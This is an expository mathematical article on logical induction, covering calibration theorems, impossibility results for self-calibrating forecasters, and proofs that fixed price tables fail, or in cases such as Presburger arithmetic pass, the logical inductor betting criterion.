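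PA eventually settles every digit, which keeps freeing the trader's allowance for new purchases. Low prices also keep recurring, so the trader buys infinitely many shares in total. The sizes of its purchases are therefore a permitted set of weights, and by pseudorandomness a tenth of the shares must pay out in the long run. By the time the trader has bought 1,000 shares, it has spent at most $90. About 100 of those shares have won, paying $100, and at most one is still unsettled. Early losses may put the trader in debt, but only by a finite amount, and after that its gains grow without limit. If the price stayed too high instead, a trader that sold at 12 cents would profit in the same way. Provability induction is the case p = 1, because a sequence of theorems is true with frequency 1 under any weighting.

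The clusters don't count as pseudorandom by this definition, since their frequency of truth never converges. A second version of the theorem covers them by restricting the weights. It fixes a function f that assigns each day n a later day f(n), and allows only weights whose total between those days stays below a constant. If f grows fast enough, this stops any one digit from dominating the count. Assuming that the parities are hard to predict, the clusters then have a frequency of 50%, and their prices approach 50 cents. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, study the same difficulty in prediction algorithms that may wait arbitrarily long for feedback.

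So a logical inductor can assign the right probability in every late cluster and still have a very poor calibration record at the end of each one. A poor score over a finite stretch of questions is weak evidence against a reasoner if the answers are correlated.

### Can anyone be calibrated on every sequence?

These guarantees seem to conflict with an older result in statistics. Dawid proved in 1982 that a coherent forecaster who learns each day's weather before making the next forecast must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. This holds for any selection of days, as long as the choice of each day does not depend on that day's weather. Dawid found the theorem embarrassing for coherence. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, but a coherent forecaster must assign probability zero to being miscalibrated in the long run, whatever the record shows. A forecaster who corrects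 for a bad record is no longer coherent. The difficulty would disappear if some distribution were calibrated on every possible sequence of weather. Dawid thought this doubtful but did not rule it out.

*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proves in less than a page that no deterministic forecasting rule can be calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes. In its example, the weather depends on the forecast. If the forecaster gives rain a probability x of at most 1/2, it rains with probability x + 1/2, and if x is above 1/2, it rains with probability 1 − x. A forecast of 30% then brings rain on 80% of days, and a forecast of 70% brings it on 30%, so the forecast never matches the actual probability of rain. In a more extreme version, due to Dawid, it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%.

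Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treated forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature. If the forecaster may not randomise, Nature can always choose weather for which the forecasts are badly calibrated. A forecaster who may toss coins, for instance to decide between announcing 30% and 60%, can bring forecasts and frequencies as close together as desired, whatever weather Nature chooses, as long as Nature chooses each day's weather without seeing how the coin landed. Very little randomness is enough. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) uses the term δ-deterministic for procedures whose possible forecasts on a given day all lie within δ of a single point.

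A forecaster can also avoid randomizing if calibration is scored less sharply. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, group nearby forecasts using continuous weights. Against the rule "rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%", a forecaster can announce 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days. It then rains every other day, and all the forecasts are close to 50%. Foster and Hart prove that some deterministic procedure achieves this smoother calibration against every opponent, including one who sees the forecast first.

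Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, had already reached a similar conclusion through betting. If a gambler's stake varies continuously with the forecast, the previous section's pricing method, applied to a single sentence, gives a forecast at which the gambler's capital cannot grow. The method fails on Oakes's weather rule only because that rule jumps at 50%. A continuous rule would, by the same fixed-point theorem, leave some forecast unchanged, and the forecaster could keep to that forecast.

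Oakes's construction cannot apply to the digits of π, which don't depend on anyone's forecast, but it does apply to the self-referential sentences from the first section. Each sentence χₙ is true exactly when its price on day n is below 50 cents, which is the same rule as in the rain example. Since the market is a deterministic program, running it settles every χₙ, and PA can prove the result. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n converges to 50 cents, or to 80 cents if the threshold is 80.

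The market would still fail completely if an observer tallied the prices below 50 cents separately from the rest, because every sentence in that group would be true and all the others false. The calibration theorem doesn't cover this tally, because its weights must fade out gradually at the edge of the price band. The observer may sharpen the edge from day to day, on any schedule that is quick to compute. If the weights of the prices below 50 cents then added up to infinity, the frequency of truth among them would be 100%, contradicting the theorem. The sum of those weights must therefore be finite, which means that the prices approach 50 cents faster than the observer can sharpen the edge.

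Foster and Vohra's forecaster must randomize so that Nature cannot know which forecast is coming. A logical inductor does not randomize, but no efficient trader can compute its exact price in time. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the price in the 80-cent case as so near the threshold that, to any efficient inspection, it looks 80% likely to fall just below. Oakes's counterexample does not apply because the theorems guarantee only a weaker standard of calibration, under which the market is calibrated as far as an observer with limited precision and computing time can tell.

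### Why calibration is not enough

A table could assign a probability of 10% on every day to every φₙ, the sentence about the digit of pi at position Ack(n, n). If the digits are pseudorandom, the table's probabilities on day n are calibrated, and unbiased under every permitted choice of weights. By this measure the table does better than a logical inductor, whose probabilities only approach 10%, with no known bound on how long they take to get close.

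But the table's prices never change. When the deductive process publishes a proof that one of these digits is a 7, a share of that sentence is worth $1 in every plausible world, yet its price is still 10 cents. A trader that waits for the proof gains 90 cents a share without risk. If it buys one share every day, it is $900 ahead after 1,000 days. The wait for the first proof may be extremely long, since the first three sentences are false and no computer will reach the fourth position, but the definition of exploitation sets no deadline. A trader can also start much sooner by selling shares of a false sentence. The third decimal of π is a 1, so once the process has refuted φ₁, the trader can sell one worthless share of it every day for 10 cents.

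A stricter use of the calibration theorem would also rule out the table. The theorem applies to every sequence of decidable sentences that an efficient program can write down, including φ₁ repeated every day. The table gives φ₁ a probability of 10% each time, but φ₁ is false, so the sentences in this sequence are true 0% of the time. Calibration on all such sequences may therefore be what separates logical inductors from distributions that never change.

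Calibration cannot be what disqualifies a constant distribution. Take one that gives every provable sentence probability 1 and every refutable sentence probability 0. Its prices equal the truth values of all decidable sentences, so every term in the bias formula is zero for any sequence of those sentences and any weights. No program can compute such a distribution for PA, so it is not a market in the strict sense, but a logical inductor's own prices converge to a distribution of this kind. The theorems above compare prices only with the truth values of sentences that the theory eventually proves or refutes. The betting test also counts a trader's gains in worlds that the deductive process has not yet ruled out, and it covers undecidable sentences.

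## A fair coin for every undecided statement: the proof

Fixed distributions fail on undecidable sentences. A rule that literally prices every such sentence at 50 cents fails immediately, though it may seem reasonable because no later proof can show that any of these prices was wrong. Let b₁ and b₂ be two sentences such that the theory leaves all four combinations of true and false open. Then "b₁ and b₂", "b₁ and not b₂", "not b₁ and b₂" and "not b₁ and not b₂" are all undecidable. At 50 cents each they cost $2 together, but exactly one of them is true in every plausible world. A trader that sells one share of each receives $2 and owes $1, and can repeat the trade every day.

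A more careful version of the rule treats b₁ and b₂ like separate tosses of a fair coin. Each costs 50 cents, each of the four combinations costs 25 cents, and the prices add up correctly. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* (Diffractor, 2018), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, proves that this version and every other fixed distribution also fail.

### A tree of coin tosses

The proof is easiest to follow with sentences that are undecidable by design. We add infinitely many new sentence symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … to the language of arithmetic, but no axioms about them. We can think of bₖ as the claim that the kth toss of a coin lands heads. The theory can't prove or refute any bₖ, or any combination of them that fixes the first few tosses. The post describes the same setup as an unknown infinite string of bits, which is also what Solomonoff's theory of prediction deals with.

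We can arrange the combinations in levels. Level 1 contains "b₁" and "not b₁". Level 2 contains the four combinations of b₁ and b₂, and level m contains the 2ᵐ sentences that fix the first m tosses. Every sentence splits into two at the next level, one for heads and one for tails, so the collection forms a binary tree.

From the first day, exactly one sentence at each level is true in every plausible world, because this depends only on "and", "or" and "not". Each sentence in the tree is always true in some plausible world, because the theory never refutes it. The sentences on any infinite path down the tree, which together fix every toss, are also always true together in some plausible world. If the theory contradicted a path, the proof would use only finitely many tosses, so the theory would already contradict some sentence on the path.

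### Prices that add up

The fair coin's prices add correctly, but those of another fixed distribution might not. If the prices of "b₁ and b₂" and "b₁ and not b₂" do not sum to the price of b₁, or if the prices of "b₁" and "not b₁" do not sum to $1, a trader can exploit the market by repeating the Dutch book against bad addition every day.

Garrabrant and colleagues use a similar trade to show that a logical inductor's prices become coherent in the limit. Their trader has to wait until the prices have almost stopped moving, because otherwise the gap might close or reverse. A trader betting against a fixed distribution doesn't have to wait, because the prices never change.

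So a fixed distribution survives these trades only if the price of every sentence in the tree equals the total price of its two continuations, and the two sentences at level 1 together cost $1. The prices at every level then add up to $1. Level m has 2ᵐ sentences, so at least one of them costs no more than 2⁻ᵐ dollars. Some sentence at level 10 costs less than a tenth of a cent, and one at level 20 costs less than a ten-thousandth of a cent.

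The next trader uses those low prices. No efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the proof can use simple arbitrage against distributions whose probabilities don't add up correctly and a different strategy against the rest.

### The trader that buys and resells

Diffractor's trader works through the tree from the top, one sentence a day. It takes the two sentences of level 1 on days 1 and 2, the four of level 2 on days 3 to 6, the eight of level 3 on days 7 to 14, and so on. Each day it sells all the shares it bought the day before and buys $1 worth of shares in that day's sentence.

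Because the prices never change, each sale brings in exactly what the shares cost. The trader's cash is therefore back at zero before every purchase, and the most it can ever lose is the dollar it has just spent. What it can gain depends on how many shares that dollar buys. At the fair coin's prices, the first purchase at some of the levels looks like this:

| Day | Sentence | Price | Shares for $1 | Net worth if true | Net worth if false |
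|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | toss 1 is heads | 50 cents | 2 | +$1 | −$1 |
| 3 | tosses 1 and 2 are heads | 25 cents | 4 | +$3 | −$1 |
| 7 | tosses 1 to 3 are heads | 12.5 cents | 8 | +$7 | −$1 |
| 1,023 | tosses 1 to 10 are heads | $1/1,024 | 1,024 | +$1,023 | −$1 |
| 1,048,575 | tosses 1 to 20 are heads | $1/1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | +$1,048,575 | −$1 |

The trader's plausible net worth never falls below −$1 and has no upper limit. The trader therefore exploits the fair coin, so the fair coin is not a logical inductor.

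The trader's net worth reaches these peaks in every world, not just those with a lucky run of heads. Exactly one sentence at each level m agrees with any given sequence of heads and tails, and on the day the trader holds that sentence, the trader's net worth in that world is 2ᵐ − 1 dollars. The peaks in every world are therefore $1, $3, $7, and so on without end.

The trader is always $1 behind between the peaks. It spends 1,024 days on level 10, and in any given world it is $1,023 ahead on one of those days and $1 behind on the other 1,023, so its average net worth over those days is zero. Someone who believed in the fair coin would also expect zero profit from each purchase. The trader still exploits the market, because exploitation depends on the highest and lowest values of its net worth, not the average.

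The trader also never collects any winnings. No share in the tree pays out, because the theory never settles a toss, and the trader sells each large position the next morning for the dollar it paid. The trader in the earlier example, which bought an undecidable sentence at a price that halved every day, did keep its shares. But a net worth of $1,023 on a single day, in a single plausible world, still belongs to the set of values that determines whether a market meets the criterion. For this reason, Diffractor suspects that the criterion is too strong.

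### Biased coins

A fixed distribution may favour heads or treat the tosses as related, but we can still find a world where the trader's peaks have no upper limit. We start at the top of the tree and always move to the cheaper of the two continuations. The price at least halves with each step, so the sentence at level m on this path costs at most 2⁻ᵐ dollars. A dollar therefore buys at least 2ᵐ shares, which put the trader at least 2ᵐ − 1 dollars ahead if the sentence is true. The path fixes every toss, so all these peaks occur in the same world.

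For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, every toss on this path is tails, and the prices are 10 cents, 1 cent, a tenth of a cent and so on. The peaks are also unlimited in the world where every toss is heads. There the price shrinks by only a tenth at each level, but it still falls below 10 cents by level 22 and below 1 cent by level 44.

Some distributions do protect a particular world. Suppose someone is unsure whether the coin is fair or has two heads, and gives each possibility a probability of 50%. The price of "the first m tosses are all heads" is then

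½ + ½ × 2⁻ᵐ,

which starts at 75 cents and falls toward 50. A dollar never buys as many as two shares, so in the world where every toss is heads, the trader is never as much as $1 ahead. In every other world there is a first tails, and from that level on, the true sentence costs half of what it would cost with a fair coin. The peaks there are about twice as high.

So the proof can guarantee only one world where the peaks in the trader's net worth grow without bound, but no distribution can limit the trader's gains in many worlds. The prices at each level total $1, so at most ten sentences per level can cost 10 cents or more. The trader's net worth therefore stays at or below $9 on at most ten paths through the tree, and at or below $99 on at most a hundred.

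### A legal order

A trader may not place the order "buy $1 worth" as it stands. At price p, it means buying 1/p shares, and the rules for traders' formulas do not allow division by a price, since a price can be below 1. If the price is zero, $1 worth of shares has no meaning. For that case, the post allows the trader, in a parenthesis, to buy "just a very large number of shares" instead.

A limit on the number of shares solves both problems. At level m, let N = 2ᵐ, and let the trader order

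N / max(1, N × p)

shares. This equals 1/p if the price is at least 1/N, and N if the price is lower. At level 10, where N is 1,024, the trader buys two shares at 50 cents, 1,024 shares at a price of $1/1,024, and 1,024 shares for nothing at a price of zero. The divisor is never below 1, so the formula is within the rules. To sell the shares the next day, the trader applies the same formula to the previous day's price, which it is allowed to look up.

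An order never costs more than $1. This limit doesn't lower the peaks that the proof depends on. The cheapest sentence at level m costs at most 1/N per share, so the trader buys the full N shares for at most $1. If the sentence is true, the trader is at least N − 1 dollars ahead.

The trader is easy to compute. It finds the sentence for day n by writing n + 1 in binary, dropping the leading 1, and reading each 0 as heads and each 1 as tails. On day 12, for instance, n + 1 is 13, which is 1101 in binary. Dropping the leading 1 leaves 101, so the sentence is "tails, heads, tails". The work grows with the number of digits in n, far more slowly than any trader's time limit. Even if that limit were lowered to n² steps, or to n, this trader could still exploit a fixed distribution.

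The trader also needs no advance knowledge of the distribution, because it reads each price when it places the order. The proof doesn't require the prices to be computable either. Garrabrant and colleagues define exploitation for any sequence of price lists, so the result also covers the distribution to which a logical inductor's prices converge.

### Finding the tree inside arithmetic

The new symbols are a convenience. PA has plenty of undecidable sentences of its own, and the theorem applies to plain PA if some of them form a suitable tree. The post proposes sentences about consistency. Write Con(T) for the claim that a theory T is consistent. Gödel's result about Con(PA) extends to stronger theories, which cannot prove their own consistency either if they are consistent. In the proposed tree, each bit answers the question whether PA is consistent when combined with everything the earlier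 bits assert, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The string 010 then stands for a conjunction of three claims:

- not Con(PA)
- Con(PA + not Con(PA))
- not Con(PA + not Con(PA) + Con(PA + not Con(PA)))

In the first reply to the post, Sam Eisenstat, a researcher in the same field, points out that not all of these strings correspond to possible worlds. For example, Con(PA + Con(PA)) implies Con(PA), because any proof from the axioms of PA is also a proof in PA + Con(PA), so if PA were inconsistent, PA + Con(PA) would be too. This rules out the post's own example, 010, because its second claim implies that PA is consistent and its first claim is that PA is inconsistent.

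Once a theory in the sequence is inconsistent, every theory that adds to it is inconsistent too, so all bits after the first 0 must also be 0. This rules out most of the tree. Only four of the eight strings at level 3 remain (111, 110, 100 and 000), and only 11 of the 1,024 strings at level 10.

Eisenstat calls the comment minor, and the theorem still holds on this thin tree. A fixed distribution has to price the impossible strings at zero, because a trader could otherwise sell them forever once the deductive process has refuted them. The prices of the m + 1 strings that remain at level m must then add up to $1, so at least one of them costs no more than $1/(m + 1). The buy-and-resell trader is guaranteed a net worth of only $10 at level 10, instead of $1,023, but the amount still grows without limit.

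On the thin tree, the peaks do not all occur in one world. Suppose a distribution gives probability 1/4 to the path of all 0s, 1/8 to the path with a single 1 before the 0s, 1/16 to the path with two, and so on, and gives the remaining 1/2 to the path of all 1s. In worlds that PA never rules out, the trader's net worth then peaks at $3 on the path of all 0s, $7 on the next path and $15 on the one after that, and stays below $1 on the path of all 1s. The trader's net worth is bounded in each world, but no single bound holds across all of them. The definition of exploitation allows each peak to occur in a different world, so the distribution is still not a logical inductor.

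To get a full tree, Eisenstat suggests sentences that "all diagonalize against themselves", meaning that each refers to the theory's proofs about it and is built to contradict them. These sentences follow the model of a construction that the 2015 post *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* presents, by Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the creators of logical induction. They wanted to define a probability distribution with accurate beliefs about its own probabilities, but the underlying theory might prove facts about the distribution that conflict with those beliefs. Their definition therefore begins with a search for a proof that the distribution does not behave in some particular way. If the search finds such a proof, the distribution behaves in that way.

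The same trick works for an infinite string of bits. We define the string by searching the proofs in PA for one which shows that the string does not begin with some particular finite sequence. If there is such a proof, the string is the sequence ruled out by the first one, followed by zeros. Otherwise, every bit is zero. This definition refers to proofs about the string it defines, which arithmetic can express by the same method that produces the self-referential sentences of the earlier sections. Let bₖ be the claim that the kth bit of this string is 1.

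Suppose PA could prove that the string does not begin with 010, and that this was the first proof of its kind. A finite search would find this proof, and PA can verify that search step by step. PA would therefore also prove that the string begins with 010, contradicting itself. So if PA is consistent, it cannot rule out 010 or any other finite sequence, and all 2ᵐ sentences at every level are undecided. In fact, the search finds nothing and every bit is zero, but PA cannot prove that.

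With this tree, the theorem holds for PA without any new symbols. It also holds for every other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list and that contains enough arithmetic to verify such a search.

### One tree is enough

The buy-and-resell trader trades only sentences from a single tree, so no other price affects it. If a market's prices on one such tree never change, an efficient trader exploits the market, even if the market changes its prices for Goldbach's conjecture and for statements about every digit of π every day.

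A market therefore isn't a logical inductor if it runs the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues for ordinary mathematics but fixes the new symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on at the fair coin's prices. A logical inductor has to change some of its prices for these coin tosses, even though no proof will ever bear on them.

The argument works only if prices stay fixed on the whole infinite tree. If a market fixed only the first ten levels at the fair coin's prices, a trader that used the same strategy on only those levels would never be more than $1,023 ahead.

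### When prices move

The trader's safety depends on getting its dollar back each morning. Suppose it buys 50 shares at 2 cents and the price falls to 1.5 cents the next day. It sells them for 75 cents, losing 25 cents. When it puts another dollar at risk, its worst plausible net worth falls to −$1.25. After a hundred such losses with no gains in between, putting another dollar at risk lowers it to −$26.

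In general, let sᵢ be the number of shares the trader buys on day i, and let φᵢ be that day's sentence. Its net worth in world W after day n's purchase is

s₁(P₂(φ₁) − P₁(φ₁)) + … + sₙ₋₁(Pₙ(φₙ₋₁) − Pₙ₋₁(φₙ₋₁)) + sₙ(W(φₙ) − Pₙ(φₙ)),

where W(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true in W and 0 otherwise. The final term is the current bet, which can lose at most $1. All the earlier terms are results of resales. They are zero if prices never change, and they are the same in every world, so a loss on a resale lowers the trader's net worth everywhere at once.

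Since the trader usually has a dollar in each position, its loss depends on the percentage by which the price falls. A fall from $1/1,024 to $1/2,048 is less than a twentieth of a cent, but it costs the trader 50 cents. Small revisions deep in the tree can therefore lose the trader as much money as large ones near the top.

Even slight losses stop the exploitation if they continue. A trader that loses an average of one cent a day is only about $20 down when it finishes level 10, on day 2,046, and may have been $1,000 ahead at some point on that level. But its losses keep growing by a cent a day, so they eventually exceed any fixed sum. A 1% fee on resales would stop the exploitation in the same way, even at constant prices, but the rules for markets do not allow such a fee.

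The buy-and-resell trader is efficient, so it cannot exploit a logical inductor. Either its losses are unbounded or its gains are bounded.

A simple second trader shows that the losses must be unbounded. Suppose that the losses and the peaks both stayed within limits. Then from some day on, the price of each day's sentence would be at least some minimum, say 1 cent, because otherwise a dollar would buy enough shares to push the peaks past their limit. The second trader sells one share of each day's sentence and never buys it back. Over the 1,024 days of level 10, it receives at least $10.24. Exactly one of that level's sentences is true in any plausible world, so it owes $1. At level 11 it receives at least $20.48 and again owes $1. It may lose a few dollars at the early levels, but after that its profit grows without limit in every plausible world. The trader would therefore exploit the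 market, which is impossible if the market is a logical inductor.

So a logical inductor defeats the buy-and-resell trader by making it lose on its resales, and the total loss eventually exceeds any fixed amount. In the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, those losses exhaust the trader's budgets. If the prices on the tree stayed at the fair coin's values forever, a copy of the trader with a large enough budget would never run out of money, and its peaks would push the trading firm's gains above the $1 limit that the daily search for prices guarantees. The search must therefore keep finding prices at which shares bought one day are worth less the next, until each copy has run out of money or stopped reaching new peaks.

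## Fixed tables that a program can compute: where the result holds and where it does not

The buy-and-resell trader exploits every fixed distribution over PA, whether or not a program can compute the prices. But a market has to be computable, and a simpler argument rules out every fixed table of prices for PA that a program can compute. Each such table is badly wrong about some sentence that PA proves or refutes, so a trader can exploit it by betting on that sentence every day. Neither argument applies to some theories weaker than PA, and for those theories a fixed table can be a logical inductor.

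### Every computable table for Peano arithmetic is wrong somewhere

A fixed table that prices any theorem below $1 fails like the one that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents, because a trader can profit by buying the theorem. A trader can also profit by selling any refutable sentence priced above zero. To rule out these trades, a fixed table must price every theorem at exactly $1 and every refutable sentence at zero.

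No program can compute such a table. If one could, a second program could sort sentences by checking whether each one's price is above 50 cents. It would output yes for every theorem, no for every refutable sentence, and either for the undecidable ones. Logicians call two sets *recursively inseparable* if no program can sort them like this ("recursive" is an older word for "computable"). The theorems and the refutable sentences of PA are recursively inseparable. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) cites a 1958 paper by the logician Raymond Smullyan for this result.

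A self-referential sentence like those in earlier sections gives a direct proof. Let χ be the sentence "the table's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". The table's program computes a price for χ, and PA can verify the computation step by step, so PA either proves or refutes χ. If the price is below 50 cents, PA proves χ, and a trader can exploit the table by buying one underpriced share every day. If the price is 50 cents or more, PA refutes χ, and a trader can exploit the table by selling one overpriced share every day.

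Correcting the price of χ does not help, because the corrected table comes from a different program, which has a χ of its own. Cheng (2022), in *Effective inseparability and some applications in meta-mathematics*, describes a stronger property that PA also has. Given any two programs that list sentences without overlap, one including all the theorems and the other all the refutable sentences, a single mechanical procedure can produce a sentence that is on neither list. A price table would put every sentence on one list or the other, so it cannot be right about all the theorems and all the refutable sentences. *On Rosser theories* (2024) shows that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, has the same property, so fixed tables fail for set theory too.

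A market must price every sentence. A program can search for a proof and a disproof of a sentence side by side, and print $1 if it finds a proof or $0 if it finds a disproof. This program is right about everything that PA settles, but it runs forever on undecidable sentences, so it gives them no price. Letting it abstain does not solve the problem. Imamura, whose subject is false answers from language models, considers programs that must always answer yes, no or "abstain". No such program can answer yes to every theorem and no to every refutable sentence. The "fair coin for every undecided statement" therefore can't be computed either, because a program that priced undecidable sentences at 50 cents and was right about the rest would be an abstaining program of this kind.

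Others have reached the same conclusion without traders. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, state that no computable distribution over PA can be coherent, so they study programs whose probabilities change and become coherent only in the limit. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, start from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's demands that any theory of inductive reasoning should have a language rich enough for science and probabilities that are accessible. They take the first demand to mean that the language includes arithmetic and the second to mean that a program can compute the probabilities, and prove that no coherent distribution can meet both.

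Their proof uses a computable coherent distribution to build a program that decides every sentence of arithmetic without contradicting PA, which is impossible by Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The program goes through the sentences in order and calls each one true or false, so that all its choices so far have a positive probability of being true together. At least one choice always works, because the probabilities of the two cases add up to the probability of the earlier choices, which is positive. This argument needs probabilities that add up correctly, whereas the argument from χ needs only the prices of theorems and refutable sentences and therefore also covers tables that are incoherent on other sentences.

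### Tables for Peano arithmetic that no program can compute

The tree argument is therefore unnecessary for markets in the strict sense. It matters because exploitation is also defined for uncomputable prices. A trader cannot exploit a coherent distribution over PA by trading on theorems and refutable sentences, so it needs another method.

Mercier and colleagues describe one family of such distributions. The construction again goes through the sentences in order, accepting each one unless PA and the sentences already accepted refute it, in which case it accepts the negation. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and all others get 0. No program can compute this table, but a program can approach it by accepting sentences provisionally and revising its choices when it finds a refutation. Its answer for each sentence changes only finitely many times, but nobody can tell in general whether the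 latest change was the last. Mercier and colleagues consider such a probability useless in practice because no finite amount of computing shows how close the current answer is to the final one.

This table is easy to exploit because it prices some undecidable sentences at zero. A trader can take one free share of such a sentence every day without ever losing money, and after 1,000 days it is $1,000 ahead in the worlds where the sentence is true. Mercier and colleagues also average several of these tables to get probabilities between 0 and 1, but some shares are still free. Each table accepts exactly one sentence at each level of the tree of coin tosses, so an average of three tables gives a positive price to at most three of the four sentences at level 2, and at least one is free.

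The table that is right about all of arithmetic has the same weakness. It prices every sentence that is true of the ordinary whole numbers at $1 and every false one at $0. Mercier and colleagues show that this is the only coherent distribution for arithmetic in which the probability of "some number has property P" is always the limit of the probabilities of "one of the first n numbers has property P". No program can compute this table, because by a theorem of Alfred Tarski no formula of arithmetic can even define it. The table correctly prices "PA is inconsistent" at $0. But PA cannot refute that sentence, so there are always plausible worlds in which it is true, and a trader can collect free shares of it forever.

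The proof needs the tree only when a distribution gives every undecidable sentence a positive price, because then no shares are free.

### A correct table for Presburger arithmetic

One theory with no undecidable sentences is *Presburger arithmetic*, the theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, … with addition but without multiplication. It can express that every number is even or odd, because "x is even" means that x = y + y for some y, but it cannot define the prime numbers. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the theory is complete, meaning that it proves or refutes every sentence in its language, and that a program can work out which. As Imamura notes, inseparability is then no obstacle. The program may be extremely slow on long sentences, but a market has no time limit.

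A program can compute a table that prices every true sentence of Presburger arithmetic at $1 and every false one at $0. This table is coherent and never wrong. Whether it passes the betting test depends on the deductive process.

Let the process publish on day n every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters, as in the standard example for PA. Let eₙ be the equation

1 + 1 + … + 1 = 0

with n ones on the left. It is false, so the table prices it at zero. It also has 2n + 1 characters. A proof contains the theorem it proves, so no theorem published by day n has more than n characters, and none of them can mention eₙ. Some worlds plausible on day n therefore still make eₙ true.

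On day 100, a trader takes 100 free shares of e₁₀₀. On day 101 it returns them, also for free, and takes 101 free shares of e₁₀₁. It does the same every day. On day n its net worth is n dollars in the plausible worlds where eₙ is true and zero in the others. Its net worth is never negative and has no upper limit, so the trader exploits the table. It is also efficient, since it only has to write down n ones.

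The operator of this market would never lose money, because none of these equations is true and no share will ever pay out. But the betting test evaluates prices against what the process has published, and by day 100 the process has published nothing that rules out e₁₀₀. By that standard, a price of zero is too low, even though it is correct. The computable tables for PA fail more seriously, because the process eventually proves or disproves χ, and a trader then profits in every plausible world.

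A logical inductor over the same process has to be less sure of these equations than the correct table is. By provability induction, its price for eₙ on day n approaches zero, but it cannot do so too quickly. Suppose that on the days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the price of eₙ were never more than 1/n dollars. A trader could buy one share on day 2, two on day 4, three on day 8, four on day 16, and so on, and keep them all. Its total cost would be at most

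1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + … = 2

dollars. On day 2ʲ it would be at least j − 2 dollars ahead in the worlds where that day's equation is true, so it would exploit the market. A logical inductor must therefore charge more than 1/n dollars on infinitely many of those days.

### When the correct table passes

The trader profits only because it can write equations faster than the process can refute them. Garrabrant and colleagues require a deductive process to be computable but set no limit on how much it publishes in a day. Since Presburger arithmetic is decidable, a process can publish the truth value of every Presburger sentence of up to 2ⁿ characters on day n.

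With this process, no efficient trader can exploit the table. A trader that takes at most n³ steps on day n can only write sentences of at most n³ characters. From day 10 on, 2ⁿ is larger than n³, so the process has already settled every sentence that the trader has ever bought or sold. Each share is then worth exactly its price in the table, so the trader's net worth is zero in every plausible world. It may have been ahead in some world during the first nine days, but only by a finite amount. The same argument applies to any other efficient trader, though perhaps from a later day.

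Relative to the faster process, the correct table is a logical inductor even though its prices never change. Any other fixed table fails, because a trader can exploit it by betting every day on a sentence it prices wrongly. Both processes eventually publish the same theorems, so the correct table fails relative to the slower one only because that process publishes them later.

This limits the claim in *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* that, by the incompleteness theorem, every deductive process for a consistent theory has a suitable tree of unproved sentences. The theorem does not apply to Presburger arithmetic, which is consistent and, with the faster process, is a counterexample to the post's title. The speed of the process makes no difference for PA, because no process ever settles the sentences in the tree.

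### One undecided coin

A fixed table can also pass when some sentences stay undecided forever, as long as there are only finitely many possible worlds. In the simplest case, the language has one basic sentence, "heads", meaning that a coin landed heads, and the deductive process never settles it. The language has infinitely many sentences, such as "heads or not heads", but there are only two possible worlds.

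Suppose a fixed table prices "heads" and "not heads" at 50 cents each. A trader that buys a share of "heads" gains 50 cents if the coin landed heads and loses 50 cents if it landed tails. Every other order also gains in one case exactly what it loses in the other. Since the prices never change, the same is always true of the trader's total, so a trader that can never lose more than $5 can never gain more than $5.

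The argument works for any finite number of worlds, as long as the table is coherent and gives each world a positive probability. Let the probabilities be p₁, …, pₖ, and let X₁, …, Xₖ be a trader's net worth in each world on some day. The price of a sentence is the total probability of the worlds in which it is true, which is also the average payout of a share. Every order therefore has an average value of zero. Adding up all the orders so far gives

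p₁X₁ + p₂X₂ + … + pₖXₖ = 0.

Now suppose that the trader never loses more than b dollars in any world. Pick a world with probability p, and let X be the trader's net worth there. The other worlds have a total probability of 1 − p, so they contribute at least −(1 − p)b to the sum. For the sum to be zero, pX can be at most (1 − p)b, and so

X ≤ b(1 − p)/p.

At p = 1/2 the limit is b, and at p = 1/100 it is 99b. The trader's gains have an upper limit in each of the finitely many worlds, so one limit covers them all and no trader exploits the table. The proof does not rely on the traders' time limits or the continuity of their orders, so it also holds for traders without those restrictions. Unlimited time helps a trader in arithmetic but not here, because the language of a single coin has no sentences about the market's own prices.

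The positive probabilities are essential, because a trader could take a free share of "not heads" every day if the table priced it at $0. But a price of zero does no harm if the process later rules out the world in which that share pays. Suppose the table has priced "heads" at $1 and "not heads" at $0 from the start, and the process publishes "heads" on day 10. A trader could take a million free shares of "not heads" on each of the first nine days and be $9 million ahead in the tails world. The process rules out that world on day 10, and the gains stop. In the Presburger example the gains never stop, because the trader can replace each refuted equation with a longer one that is still open.

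### What the theorem needs

Ten fair coins give 1,024 worlds, so a trader that risks $1 can gain at most $1,023. Each additional coin roughly doubles that limit, and with infinitely many coins there is no limit.

The number of worlds matters only because it keeps prices from falling too low. Suppose a fixed distribution is coherent and, from some day on, every sentence short enough for an efficient trader to write costs at least 1 cent if it is still true in some plausible world. Each possible combination of truth values for the sentences a trader has bought or sold so far is also a sentence that an efficient trader could write, so it costs at least 1 cent. Together the combinations cost $1, so there are at most 100 of them, and the averaging argument applies with these combinations as the worlds. A trader that never loses more than b dollars can then gain at most 99b dollars.

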